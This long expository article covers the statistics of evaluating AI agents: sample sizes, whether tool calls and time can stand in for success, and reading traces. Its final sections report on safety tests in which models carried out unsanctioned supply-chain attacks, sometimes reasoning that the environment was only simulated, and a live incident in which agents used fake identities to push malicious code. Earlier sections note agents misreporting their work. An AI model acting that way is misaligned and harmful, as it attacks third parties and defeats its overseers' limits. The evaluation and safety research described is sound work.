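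The number of steps is still a much more sensitive measure than the pass rate here. For the developers' files, the same calculation gives about 240 trials per condition to detect the increase in steps, 700 to detect the increase in cost and 2,750 to detect the rise in passes. Detecting the increase in steps therefore takes less than a tenth as many trials as detecting the rise in passes, but still twelve times as many as the team's experiment had.

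The increase can be harder to detect for a single agent. Sonnet 4.5's average on SWE-bench Lite rose from 54.4 steps to 57.2. The paper gives a ± figure beside each average without defining it, though in its table of pass rates ± denotes the standard error. If it means the same for steps, single trials have a standard deviation of about 39 steps, and detecting the rise takes about 3,000 unpaired trials per condition. If ± is instead half the width of a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 19 steps, and detecting the rise takes about 750 trials per condition. In either case, twenty trials per condition have only a 6 or 7 percent chance of producing a significant result. They could reliably detect a rise only if it were at least about 35 steps under the first interpretation, or 18 under the second.

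Running each task under both conditions would reduce the 3,000 trials to 1,500 paired tasks if the step counts in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, and to 600 if the correlation were 0.8. Even with a correlation of 0.8 and the more favourable reading of ±, the comparison would need 150 tasks.

The invented team found that tool calls increased by 30 percent. Averaged over the four agents, generated instruction files increased steps by about 7 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 13 percent on CTXBench. Steps and tool calls are different counts, and instruction files can differ greatly, but if the team's file resembles these, the true increase is probably well below 30 percent, and the team got a significant result partly by luck.

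### Fewer tasks, repeated three times

Khatri (2026) ran an experiment closer in size to the team's in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each task three times with no context file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with a set of wiki pages it could open when needed. For two of the repositories, the wiki contained 10 to 18 times as many words as the context file, so the third condition changed both the content and how the agent received it.

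Claude Code passed 24 of 45 trials with no file, 25 with the file and 25 with the wiki. Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51 trials in the same three conditions. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in every condition, and its output tokens and running time changed by less than 4 percent. Claude Code's number of tool calls did not change significantly either.

In Khatri's equivalence analysis, every difference in pass rate falls within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but in the paper's simulation, the design would miss a 30-point effect 43 percent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, because an interval narrow enough to exclude a 10-point difference implies a minimum detectable effect of roughly 11 points. The likely explanation is that most tasks passed every time or failed every time under all three conditions, which can make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Khatri calls the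 bounds descriptive and doesn't claim that the experiment had enough power to establish equivalence.

The choice of tasks also affects a pass rate, because a task that one agent always passes or always fails may give mixed results for another. Codex failed one task in all nine trials, while Claude Code passed it in four of nine. On another, Claude Code passed all nine trials and Codex passed six. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six gave mixed results for one agent but not the other. Tasks selected because they are of medium difficulty for one agent may therefore include few that are informative about another. Khatri chose four tasks because Codex sometimes passed them. On those tasks, Codex passed seven of twelve trials with no file and five of twelve with each kind of context, a difference that could easily be chance.

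More repeats per task can help if results on the same task vary. In the simulation, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 percent, although Khatri writes that more repeats barely help. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80 percent power required 120 to 200 tasks.

The repository for the compiler opshin had a context file warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per trial without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the wiki, which for this repository contained the same text. The average trial shortened from about 45 minutes to 34. Each condition had only about fifteen trials (five tasks with three runs each), and the time difference was not significant (p = 0.125). Khatri also found the pattern after looking at the data. However, the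 change in behavior is consistent with the warning in the file, which makes the result more plausible than an unexplained change in latency of the same size. A new experiment could test it using the number of full-suite runs as the main measure.

### Tokens from the added text itself

An instruction file adds input tokens even if it doesn't change what the agent does, because the harness sends the file to the model again at every step. A file of L tokens adds k × L input tokens to a trial of k steps. In the earlier example of a conversation that grows by 1,000 tokens per step, the input totals 55,000 tokens over ten steps. A 1,000-token file raises that to 65,000, an increase of 18 percent.

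A change in behavior adds to this. If the agent takes twelve steps with the file instead of ten, it reads 78,000 tokens of conversation and 12,000 tokens of repeated file, 90,000 in all. Of the 35,000 extra tokens, 12,000 come from the file's text and 23,000 from the two additional steps. An evaluator who knows the file's length and the number of steps can separate the two parts this way, as long as the harness doesn't shorten the conversation during the run.

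Caching often keeps the charge for repeated text small. At the example prices given earlier, sending the 1,000-token file twenty times costs $0.04 without a cache and about $0.004 with one. Token counts can therefore overstate the cost of a cached file.

Gloaguen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite may include such an effect. A generated file raised the agent's average number of steps only from 12.5 to 12.7, but the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.43 in the first version of the paper. The agent also used 22 percent more reasoning tokens, so the file's own text accounts for only part of the increase. The size of the increase is uncertain because the cost with the complete file was $0.33 in the revised version's follow-up experiment.

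Khatri hypothesises that token use differs between studies of context files because of the mechanics of adding text. This can explain why context files raised cost in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. It is a weaker explanation for the results of an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which, according to Khatri's summary, found shorter running times and fewer output tokens with context files. Adding text to the input cannot by itself reduce the output. Khatri also suggests that the two studies disagree about success because they used different families of agents, but this assumes that Gloaguen and colleagues used only Claude agents, when two of their four agents ran in Codex.

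The same problem affects Khatri's clearest efficiency result. Claude Code wrote fewer tokens to the provider's cache with the wiki than with no file on all 11 tasks compared (p = 0.012 after correction). Khatri attributes this to the short hint that replaced the full file in the prompt. That would explain a saving relative to the full file, but the prompt was even shorter with no file. The saving must have another cause, such as a change in what the agent read or wrote.

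Testing an irrelevant skill of about the same length as the real one can isolate the effect of length. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yang and Ding that included this control. The invented team could do the same by adding a third condition with a 1,000-token file about something unrelated. If tool calls rose only with the real file, that would suggest the instructions were responsible, whereas a rise with both files would suggest that the extra text was, since it can distract an agent.

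Longer prompts that bring no benefit still reduce efficiency, because the evaluator pays for the extra tokens. If an increase in token use comes simply from the length of the instruction file, a team can shorten the file or move part of it into a document that the agent opens only when needed, without rewriting the instructions.

### Skills that cause failures or extra work

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, tested whether skills (folders of task instructions) can make an agent fail or work less efficiently. They ran an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks, trying each task with no skill, with the benchmark's own skill and with up to five similar skills from public websites. They counted a failure as harm from a skill if the agent failed with that skill but passed the same task with no skill or a different one. They counted an efficiency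 harm if the agent passed in both trials but used more tokens and more time with the skill, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

After removing duplicates and unclear cases, the researchers had 125 failures and 182 efficiency harms, and read the traces to find the cause of each. In 114 of the efficiency harms, the skill made the agent do more work, most often by repeating tests and checks after the task was done (67) or by building the result in an unnecessarily heavy way (30). Added text was the main cause of another 46. The remaining 22 involved installing or repairing software that the skill had recommended.

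In 82 of the 125 failures, the agent incorrectly implemented or omitted something the task required. One spreadsheet task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided exports minus imports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. Such a mistake requires no extra tool calls, so an evaluator who measured only effort would have no reason to suspect it.

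In four cases, the skill caused both harms because it prescribed so much exploration or checking that the agent ran out of budget before producing the required file. With a larger budget, the same skill might have reduced only efficiency.

The researchers selected these cases for being harmful, so the numbers show the kinds of harm that skills can do but not how often they do it. Some of the cases are probably also due to chance, as Dong and colleagues do not describe repeated runs of the same set-up. If an agent solves a task half the time and a skill has no effect, the agent will still fail with the skill and pass without it in one pair out of four. Chance affects efficiency comparisons too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's cost data imply a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, at which the trial with a harmless skill would cost more than twice as much as the other in about 15 percent of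 pairs. The rule that tokens and time must both rise removes some of these false alarms.

Reading the traces gives more evidence, especially when the agent's mistake repeats wording from the skill, but it cannot establish that the agent would have avoided the mistake without the skill. Running each flagged pair ten more times would answer that question for that task and be affordable for a few hundred cases.

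### Rearranged and revised skills

Chen and colleagues compared a single-file skill with the same skill split into several files, changing the arrangement but not the knowledge. They used a program and a language model to check that the knowledge was the same, and reviewed the three disputed items by hand. The pass rate was 4.1 points higher with the split version, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either side. The agent did better with the split version on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 44.

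Effort changed far more clearly, but partly because of the design. The agent opened an average of 3.85 skill files and other resources per trial, up from 1.18. An agent with a single file has little else to open, so splitting the file was almost certain to raise this count. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked a language model to judge when the agent used a resource, for example to write, check or repair code. These uses rose from 1.33 to 3.92 per trial. This is better evidence of a change in behavior, though it depends on the judge and on how the researchers divided the trace into events.

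In tasks with strict numerical tolerances and in scientific computing, the agent used the split skill more often but passed less often. Its pass rate rose in programming and security tasks, where it could run tests on its own work. These groups contain few tasks, and the researchers present the pattern as a diagnosis of particular cases. Overall, the split version cost more per trial but took slightly less time, so whether effort rose or fell depends on the measure.

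Wang and colleagues studied smaller changes by comparing the first and last versions of real skills that their authors had revised. They selected revisions that added or removed a rule a program can check, such as an instruction to run a specific command or read a particular file. They wrote requests that needed the rule and gave models either the old or the new version of the skill.

In single answers, the new version used 18 to 19 percent more input tokens but produced shorter output. When agents worked on multi-step tasks in a sandbox, the researchers did not detect any increase in token use from the revision. Loading a skill's main text, whether old or new, raised token use by 50 percent on average. In about one in five combinations of rule and model, the revision added tokens without a detectable benefit.

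The most sensitive measure in this study was whether the model followed the rule. Across 16 openly available models, adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 points. By the usual formula, about twenty trials per condition are enough to detect a difference of that size with 80 percent power, whatever the starting rate. In one example, the revised skill included an instruction to read a project index. Models mentioned the index in none of 80 answers with the old version and in 43 of 80 with the new one. At the same rates, twenty answers per version would give 0 against about 11, with a p-value of roughly 0.0001.

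A pass/fail measure can therefore work well at twenty trials if it records the behavior that the change should affect. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar contrast in their traces, where agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Both results show that agents notice instructions, but following an instruction is useful only if the instruction is good. Wang and colleagues had people judge the agents' finished work without telling them which version of the skill each agent had used. Correctness rose by about 10 points for the three agents they assessed, a difference that takes roughly 390 trials per condition to detect.

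The requests also favoured the revised skills, because each request was written to require the new rule. In everyday work the rule would often be irrelevant, but its text would still be in the prompt whenever the agent loaded the skill. When agents in the sandbox had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, they kept only about half of the gain in the required actions.

### A change that affects passes more than effort

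Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsInjector*, found cases within one system where effort changed more than success and cases where it did not, although the studies of context files may suggest that it always does. Their software chooses which skills to show an agent for each task, then rewrites their descriptions so that they overlap less. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with five runs per task, and recorded the average number of messages the agent sent.

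| Condition | Airline: passed, messages | Retail: passed, messages | Telecom: passed, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 37.6%, 25.4 | 51.2%, 24.7 | 40.0%, 55.4 |
| Chosen skills, original descriptions | 55.2%, 36.7 | 59.6%, 33.2 | 65.8%, 67.6 |
| Chosen skills, rewritten descriptions | 60.0%, 28.5 | 61.4%, 25.7 | 67.0%, 61.5 |

Adding the full system to an agent with no skills raised the pass rate by 22 points in the airline tasks and 27 points in the telecom tasks. It also raised the number of messages by 12 and 11 percent, respectively. Detecting the gains in pass rate takes about 75 trials per condition for airline and 50 for telecom. The paper doesn't report how much the number of messages varied. If its coefficient of variation were 0.4, detecting the increases in messages would take roughly 175 and 215 trials per condition, so pass rate would be the more sensitive measure.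 If it were 0.2, the two measures would need similar numbers of trials.

In retail, rewriting the descriptions changed the pass rate by only 1.8 points, a difference that would take more than 11,000 trials per condition to detect. Without the rewriting, the agent sent 29 percent more messages. If the coefficient of variation is 0.4, about 36 trials would be enough to detect that difference.

The airline results also show that the number of messages can be a misleading substitute for success. The agent with no skills sent the fewest messages and failed most often. Some of its conversations may have been short because it gave up or made a wrong decision early. In every domain, the condition with the fewest messages was the worst of the three.

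### Changes to the software around the model

Harness updates can raise token use by more than most context files do. According to Wang and colleagues, Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed across 35 harness releases and found that tokens per task rose by more than 70 percent, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. With twenty trials per condition and a coefficient of variation of 0.6, the smallest detectable rise is about 1.7-fold, so a team that compared an early release with a late one might well have noticed the increase. A team that compared each release with the one before would have been much less likely to notice a change. If the growth were spread evenly over the 34 updates, each would add only about 1.6 percent.

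A release usually changes many things at once, including prompts, tools and how the harness manages long conversations. The experiment therefore shows that the software increased token use, but not which changes caused the increase. The lack of a statistically significant gain in tasks solved also doesn't rule out a real gain.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested which part of a harness feature was responsible for its effect. Their software checks the results that tools return to an agent. If a result looks wrong, such as a negative price, the software adds a note that names the problem and lists alternative tools. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 tasks with deliberately corrupted tool results, these notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In separate controls, a warning without the list of tools brought no measurable gain, but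 the gain returned when the list was restored. This comparison is close to the irrelevant-text control because the agent receives a warning in both conditions.

The controls showed no detectable difference from giving more detail about the fault or changing when the note appeared. The size of the effect that such a result can rule out depends on how many tasks change outcome between the two conditions. If 30 percent do, the minimum detectable effect is about 22 points with 50 paired tasks, 17 with 80, and 14 with 114. The entire benefit of the notes was about 17 points, so either change could account for much of that benefit and still show no detectable difference in 50 pairs.

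Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested the notes on 32 tasks from a different benchmark, AppWorld, and found no net effect. The same limit applies here. If outcomes changed at the same rate, a test of that size would usually miss an effect smaller than 27 points. The notes may not help on AppWorld, or they may help as much as they did on the original tasks.

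## Recorded traces and what extra tool calls or time mean

The invented team's agent made 3.6 more tool calls per trial with the instruction file, but the averages don't show whether the extra calls were wasted. Several researchers have used traces to find out when extra tool calls or time are a bad sign.

### Calls beyond what a task needs

Extra tool calls are easiest to identify as waste when the evaluator knows how many a task needs. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for 58 Chinese-language tasks in which an agent books rides for a simulated user. People first did each task with the same tools. The researchers used the median number of tool calls and messages to the user as a reference, and counted anything above it as excess.

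In one trial, the small model Ministral 3B had to book a ride to a McDonald's. It succeeded but made 25 tool calls, compared with 7 in the reference. It searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had been given, and it retried bookings.

To decide how much excess effort should count, Han and colleagues showed annotators pairs of successful trials on the same task and asked which was more efficient. They gave each trial a cost

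C = a × (excess calls) + b × (excess messages)

and modelled the probability that an annotator prefers trial i to trial j as 1/(1 + exp(C_i − C_j)). From 320 judgements they estimated a at 0.12 and b at 0.24. A trial with five fewer excess calls than its rival is therefore preferred about 65 percent of the time, and one with five fewer excess messages about 77 percent. A successful trial scores exp(−C), which is 1 with no excess and 0.11 for the trip to McDonald's.

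On average, then, people do see extra calls as a drawback. But on new tasks, the number of calls predicted preferences poorly when the two trials differed only in tool calls. In 22 such pairs, annotators preferred the trial with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. Han and colleagues read the 11 pairs that their score had got wrong and found that the extra calls in every pair were mainly useful checks. In one pair, the user had asked for a male driver and a no-smoking car, then changed the pick-up time. The trial with 5 calls lost those requests, while the trial with 10 applied them again to both bookings.

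Twenty-two pairs are too few to show that the count is useless, since the 95% interval for the share preferring fewer calls runs from about 28 to 72 percent. Still, the annotators could see a difference in the traces that the number of calls did not capture. A second annotator agreed with the first on 78 percent of 23 such pairs, while the score agreed with the two annotators on only 52 and 61 percent.

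### Longer trials on harder tasks

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared traces from ten coding agents, all using models from 2025 or earlier, on SWE-bench tasks. Claude 3.5 in the SWE-agent harness averaged about 23 steps on the tasks it passed and 36 on those it failed. The failed tasks were also harder, so the extra steps may reflect difficulty rather than a trial going wrong.

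Agentless, a second harness that uses the same model, makes it possible to compare SWE-agent's steps on tasks of similar difficulty. SWE-agent averaged 30.7 steps on the 15 tasks that only it solved and 33.3 on the 63 that only Agentless solved. The paper's difficulty scores for the two groups are almost identical. The 13-step gap shrinks to 2.6 steps in this comparison, which suggests that it came mainly from differences in task difficulty.

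The number of files an agent uses has the same problem. Oderinwale reports that each model usually has a tipping point beyond which opening more files is a sign of struggle. The plot shows files changed rather than opened. Pass rates do fall as agents change more files, but a bug that requires changes in many files is probably harder to fix. Browsing made up a larger share of the actions in successful trials than in failed ones, so reading files is not a bad sign in itself.

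A more specific warning sign is five or more edits in a row. Claude 3.5 passed 11 percent of trials with such a streak and 26 percent of those without one. An agent that keeps editing without running a test or reading the result may be guessing, although hard tasks could also cause both the streaks and the failures.

The relationship between steps and success reverses when we compare different agents. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 averaged 64.8 steps and solved 59.0 percent of its tasks, while Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1 steps and solved 11.7 percent. Similarly, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence per trace when working as agents in chemistry, physics and materials science.

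Each agent therefore tends to fail on the tasks where it takes more steps, even though the agents that take more steps overall tend to succeed more often. The hypothetical team can't infer from either pattern what happens when a file makes the same agent take more steps on the same task.

### Failures with few calls or none

Some agents fail by stopping too soon. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. Its software blocked the final request, so the agents didn't buy or submit anything. Each trial had a 30-minute limit. The table shows the median duration of passed and failed trials, and the share of all trials that reached the limit without passing.

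| Model | Pass rate | Passed (seconds) | Failed (seconds) | Reached limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 698 | 540 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 669 | 620 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,089 | 1,829 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 605 | 764 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 594 | 577 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 646 | 1,066 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 437 | 188 | 3.9% |
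| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 313 | 460 | 7.2% |

Failed trials were shorter than successful ones for four models and longer for the other four. GLM-5's figure of 1,829 seconds for failed trials mostly reflects the 30-minute limit, and those trials might have lasted much longer without it. GPT-5.4 tended to give up early. It averaged 13 tool calls per trial, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5, which passed four times as many tasks. An evaluator who counted only tool calls would have judged GPT-5.4 more efficient.

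A model's failed trials can take less time than its successful ones but use more tool calls. This happened with Sonnet 4.6, whose failed trials had a median of 120 calls, against 64 for its successful ones. One reason is that the call figures leave out trials that never properly started. The median over all its trials was 61, below both figures, so many of the omitted trials probably made few calls.

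Zhang and colleagues also read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures. In eight, a website's defences against bots blocked the agent, in seven it stopped just before submitting, and in three it got stuck in a loop on a changing page. A file that causes more loops would raise the average number of calls and one that makes the agent stop early would lower it, but either could reduce the pass rate.

In the extreme case, an agent stops using its tools. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases. On a harder set of 525 questions, GLM-5.1 gave 65 percent of its answers without a tool call, DeepSeek-V4 62 percent, and Qwen3.6 only 22 percent. Treating fewer calls as better performance would make the first two models appear to improve greatly on these harder questions.

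It is less clear that skipping the tools made the answers worse. Jeong tested models with and without tools on 657 difficult questions, counting a question as solved if the answer earned at least half the credit on a checklist graded by a language model. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6 percent with tools and 30.8 percent without, while GPT-5.5 solved 66.7 percent with tools and 60.8 percent without. Jeong concludes from overlapping confidence intervals that tools gave no measurable advantage, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Comparing GPT-5.5's two rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the tools may have helped that model a little.

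### What a surrogate endpoint must satisfy

Medical researchers often face a similar choice between a measure that is quick to collect and an outcome that matters. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Correlation with the outcome is not enough to make it a good substitute.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, is the standard warning about relying on surrogate measures. It tested encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the frequent irregular heartbeats associated with a higher risk of death after a heart attack. The drugs increased the risk of death. Of the 755 patients given one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

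In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. It also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. In other words, once the value of the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received gives no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

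The heart drugs failed this last requirement because they could also cause deaths in ways that the count of irregular heartbeats did not reflect.

Tool calls are a valid surrogate for success only if trials with the same number of calls pass equally often with and without the instruction file. This is unlikely, because a file can cause a wrong answer without adding calls, as the spreadsheet skill did. Models that take similar numbers of steps can also differ in how often they succeed. In SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 averaged 32.7 and 33.6 steps, but they solved 23.9 and 50.7 percent of tasks. The invented team can't test the requirement of equal pass rates on its own data, because only five of its forty trials failed.

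In the controlled comparisons of files and skills, effort rose in some cases where the pass rate rose and in others where it fell. These results don't support using tool calls as a rough guide to the pass rate, which could be useful if changes that raised tool calls had nearly always lowered the pass rate in earlier experiments.

Tool calls and time matter to an evaluator who cares about cost, even if they don't predict anything else. But twenty trials per condition can't establish that the results are equally good, so the evaluator has to examine the calls to find out whether the extra work was wasted.

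### Separating checks from repetition

In one *ClawBench* task, agents had to create a meeting poll on the website Doodle with four possible times. Qwen 3.5 passed in 40 turns. GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen scripts to get past the calendar and gave up after 47 turns. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of time after 163 turns, and it received the same validation error in 125 of them. The number of turns makes Gemini's failure obvious but hardly distinguishes Qwen's success from GPT-5.4's failure.

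Sorting calls by type doesn't necessarily help distinguish passed trials from failed ones. Clicks made up 25 percent of Sonnet 4.6's calls in passed trials and 20 percent in failed ones, and typing made up 15 and 16 percent, respectively. A classification is more useful if it records what each call contributed to the task.

A program can identify some wasted calls, for example by flagging any request that the agent repeats when nothing has changed since it was last made. Repeating a request after a change can be sensible, as it was when the ride-hailing agent matched a driver again for the new pick-up time. In *RideWay*, 18 of the tools only read information and 8 can change it, so a program could clear its record of earlier requests whenever the agent uses one of those eight.

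This rule would miss much of Gemini's loop because the agent changed its request each time, adding the word "Inner" to the name of a page element about 108 times. A rule that flags several identical errors in a row would catch it. Oderinwale's software, ProcGrep, can search traces for such patterns and returns the same result every time it runs.

Rules are less reliable for judging whether a check was useful. Ríos-García and colleagues labelled each step of an agent's reasoning and looked for cases where the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In one trace, the agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, never consulted the list, and guessed. The request itself was reasonable, so an annotator has to read the later steps to see that it was wasted.

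A check can also be unnecessary if the agent reads the result. Repeated testing after the task was finished was the most common cause of efficiency harm in the skills that Dong and colleagues examined. The annotator therefore needs a rule for deciding when the agent already had enough evidence, and people may disagree about that.

### Labour and grader error

Reading traces takes time. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, two experts labelled 773 traces by hand, with one expert per trace after a shared practice round. The invented team's forty trials contain 552 tool calls. At half a minute per call, one person would need about four and a half hours to read them, and having a second person check the labels would double that. This is practical for one comparison but not for every small change to a prompt.

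A language model can do the labelling more cheaply, but its accuracy depends on how well the evaluator defines the labels. Ríos-García and colleagues had an expert revise the instructions until the model's labels matched the expert's own. On a sample of 25 traces, the model then agreed with people on 95.7 percent of labels, while people agreed with each other on 92.6 percent. Oderinwale had much less success in asking models to classify agents' procedures. Judges from different model families had a kappa below 0.05, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

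Raw agreement can look high when one label is much more common than the other. In *ClawBench*, a language model graded the outcomes, and a person graded the same 153 trials for two of the agents. For GPT-5.4, the two graders agreed on 85 percent of the verdicts but not on a single pass. The model grader passed 10 trials and the person passed 13 different ones, so nearly all of the agreement came from the many obvious failures. For Sonnet 4.6, which passed far more often, one grader passed 51 trials and the other passed 53, with 47 passed by both.

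Errors in classifying calls can also create a false difference between conditions. Suppose the team's agent makes one pointless call per trial with or without the file, and all 3.6 extra calls it makes with the file are useful. If the annotator wrongly labels 10 percent of useful calls as pointless, the average number of calls labeled pointless will be 2.1 without the file and about 2.5 with it. The file will appear to cause 17 percent more pointless calls only because it leads to more useful calls for the annotator to mislabel.

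### Whether to grade outcomes before paths

Anthropic's guide to evaluations advises teams to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid solutions that the evaluator didn't foresee. A grader that requires particular calls in a particular order would fail those solutions. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach. Their grader compares each trial with a person's but accepts a different route to an equivalent result.

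Grading the result also avoids relying on the agent's own account. On a food-delivery task, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that both items in its basket were correct, but the order it tried to submit had no basket number, so the website could not have accepted it.

A flawed process doesn't always lead to a bad result. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 82 percent of traces on tasks with a well-defined procedure, and in 60 percent of traces on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Yet the agents did best on the tasks with a well-defined procedure. Ranking these two groups of tasks by how often agents ignored evidence, instead of by pass rate, would have reversed their order.

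The reason to read traces is that a pass does not show how the agent obtained it. Ríos-García and colleagues found that 53 percent of traces across all their tasks contained hypotheses the agent never tested. They argue that grading only outcomes cannot detect this, and that a correct answer reached this way gives little reason to trust the agent on a new problem. In *ClawBench*, an agent passed a task involving the charity Make-A-Wish even though it had invented a phone number that was not in the user's details. The ride-hailing trial in which the agent lost the user's choice of driver also passed.

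These two graders may have been too lenient. A stricter one could check the phone number and the driver without looking at the steps the agent took. This would catch mistakes that are visible in the final result, but it would not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer.

Repeating a trial can show whether a success was luck, without anyone reading a trace. In two of the scientific domains, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts. But the evaluator has to run more trials and still won't know what went wrong.

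Evaluators can grade outcomes first and read traces afterwards, as long as the grades don't influence how the traces are read. An annotator who knows that a long trial failed may see its repeated steps as aimless, but see the same steps as careful checking if the trial passed. The hypothetical team could avoid this by grading all forty results first, then giving the traces to someone who doesn't know which trials passed or which ones had the instruction file.

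## Safety tests and the detection of harmful actions

An agent can pass a trial with a normal number of tool calls and still do something harmful. Suppose the invented team's agent fixes a bug in twelve calls, one of which copies customer records into a public folder. The tests pass, and twelve calls is the team's average without the instruction file, so neither the pass rate nor the call count reveals the copying. To measure how often this happens, the team has to decide which actions count as harmful, check every trial for them, and report the share of trials that contain at least one.

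The share of trials that contain a harmful action can be analyzed with the same statistics as a pass rate, since each trial either contains one or doesn't. But harmful actions are usually much rarer than failures, so small tests often find none.

### What zero in twenty trials rules out

If an agent does something harmful with probability r in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without doing so with probability (1−r)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

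(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty trials, the bound is 13.9 percent. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/n for n trials, because ln(1−r) is close to −r for small r and ln 0.05 is close to −3. It gives 15 percent for twenty trials and is more accurate for larger tests.

| True rate of harmful trials | Chance of at least one in 20 trials | Trials needed to see one with 95 percent probability |
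|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |

If an agent does something harmful in 1 percent of its runs, 82 percent of twenty-trial tests will find no harmful runs. If people ran that agent 10,000 times a day, about 100 runs a day would be harmful.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, in a note added after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

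Detecting a difference between two conditions is harder than detecting a single harmful action. If no trial without the instruction file contains a harmful action, the difference is significant under Fisher's test only if at least five of the twenty trials with the file contain one. But the team shouldn't wait for five before acting. One trial in which the agent publishes customer records shows that it can do so, even though the 95% interval for how often it does runs from 0.1 to 25 percent.

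### Simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AISI test in which such attacks happened often enough to compare models. The researchers gave agents a difficult hacking challenge and listed the networks they were allowed to attack. The agents appeared to have internet access, but other language models simulated every tool result. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity. They ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

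GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because some runs ended while the agent was at an earlier stage of the attack.

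With twenty runs of each model, these rates would typically produce about six attacks by GPT-6 Astra and one by GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. A test of this size would find a significant difference only about 36 percent of the time. In 27 percent of such tests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete no attacks. By the usual formula, 80 percent power requires about 40 runs per model.

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but it ran on a smaller set of scenarios, and the attack rates this result rules out depend on the number of runs. Twenty runs without an attack would be compatible with any rate up to 13.9 percent, so GPT-5.5 could still be as likely to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifty runs without an attack would lower that limit to 5.8 percent.

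These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is more plausible for twenty different scenarios than for repeated runs of a few. In ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behavior in early testing, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs, well above its overall rate.

The main limitation is that GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes gave that possibility as a reason to attack. It seemed to do so more often than the older models, which may explain part of the difference between them. Souly and colleagues still consider the behavior concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real.

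Tests in different settings can rank the same models differently. OpenAI reports that in its own browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deleting data. The two results are compatible because one model can be more careful than another in office work and less careful in a hacking challenge, so neither test is enough to show which model is safer overall.

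### An incident on the live internet

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behavior outside a simulation. In July 2026, the institute was testing seven models on hacking challenges with real internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent used fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The investigation found that the actions caused no real-world harm.

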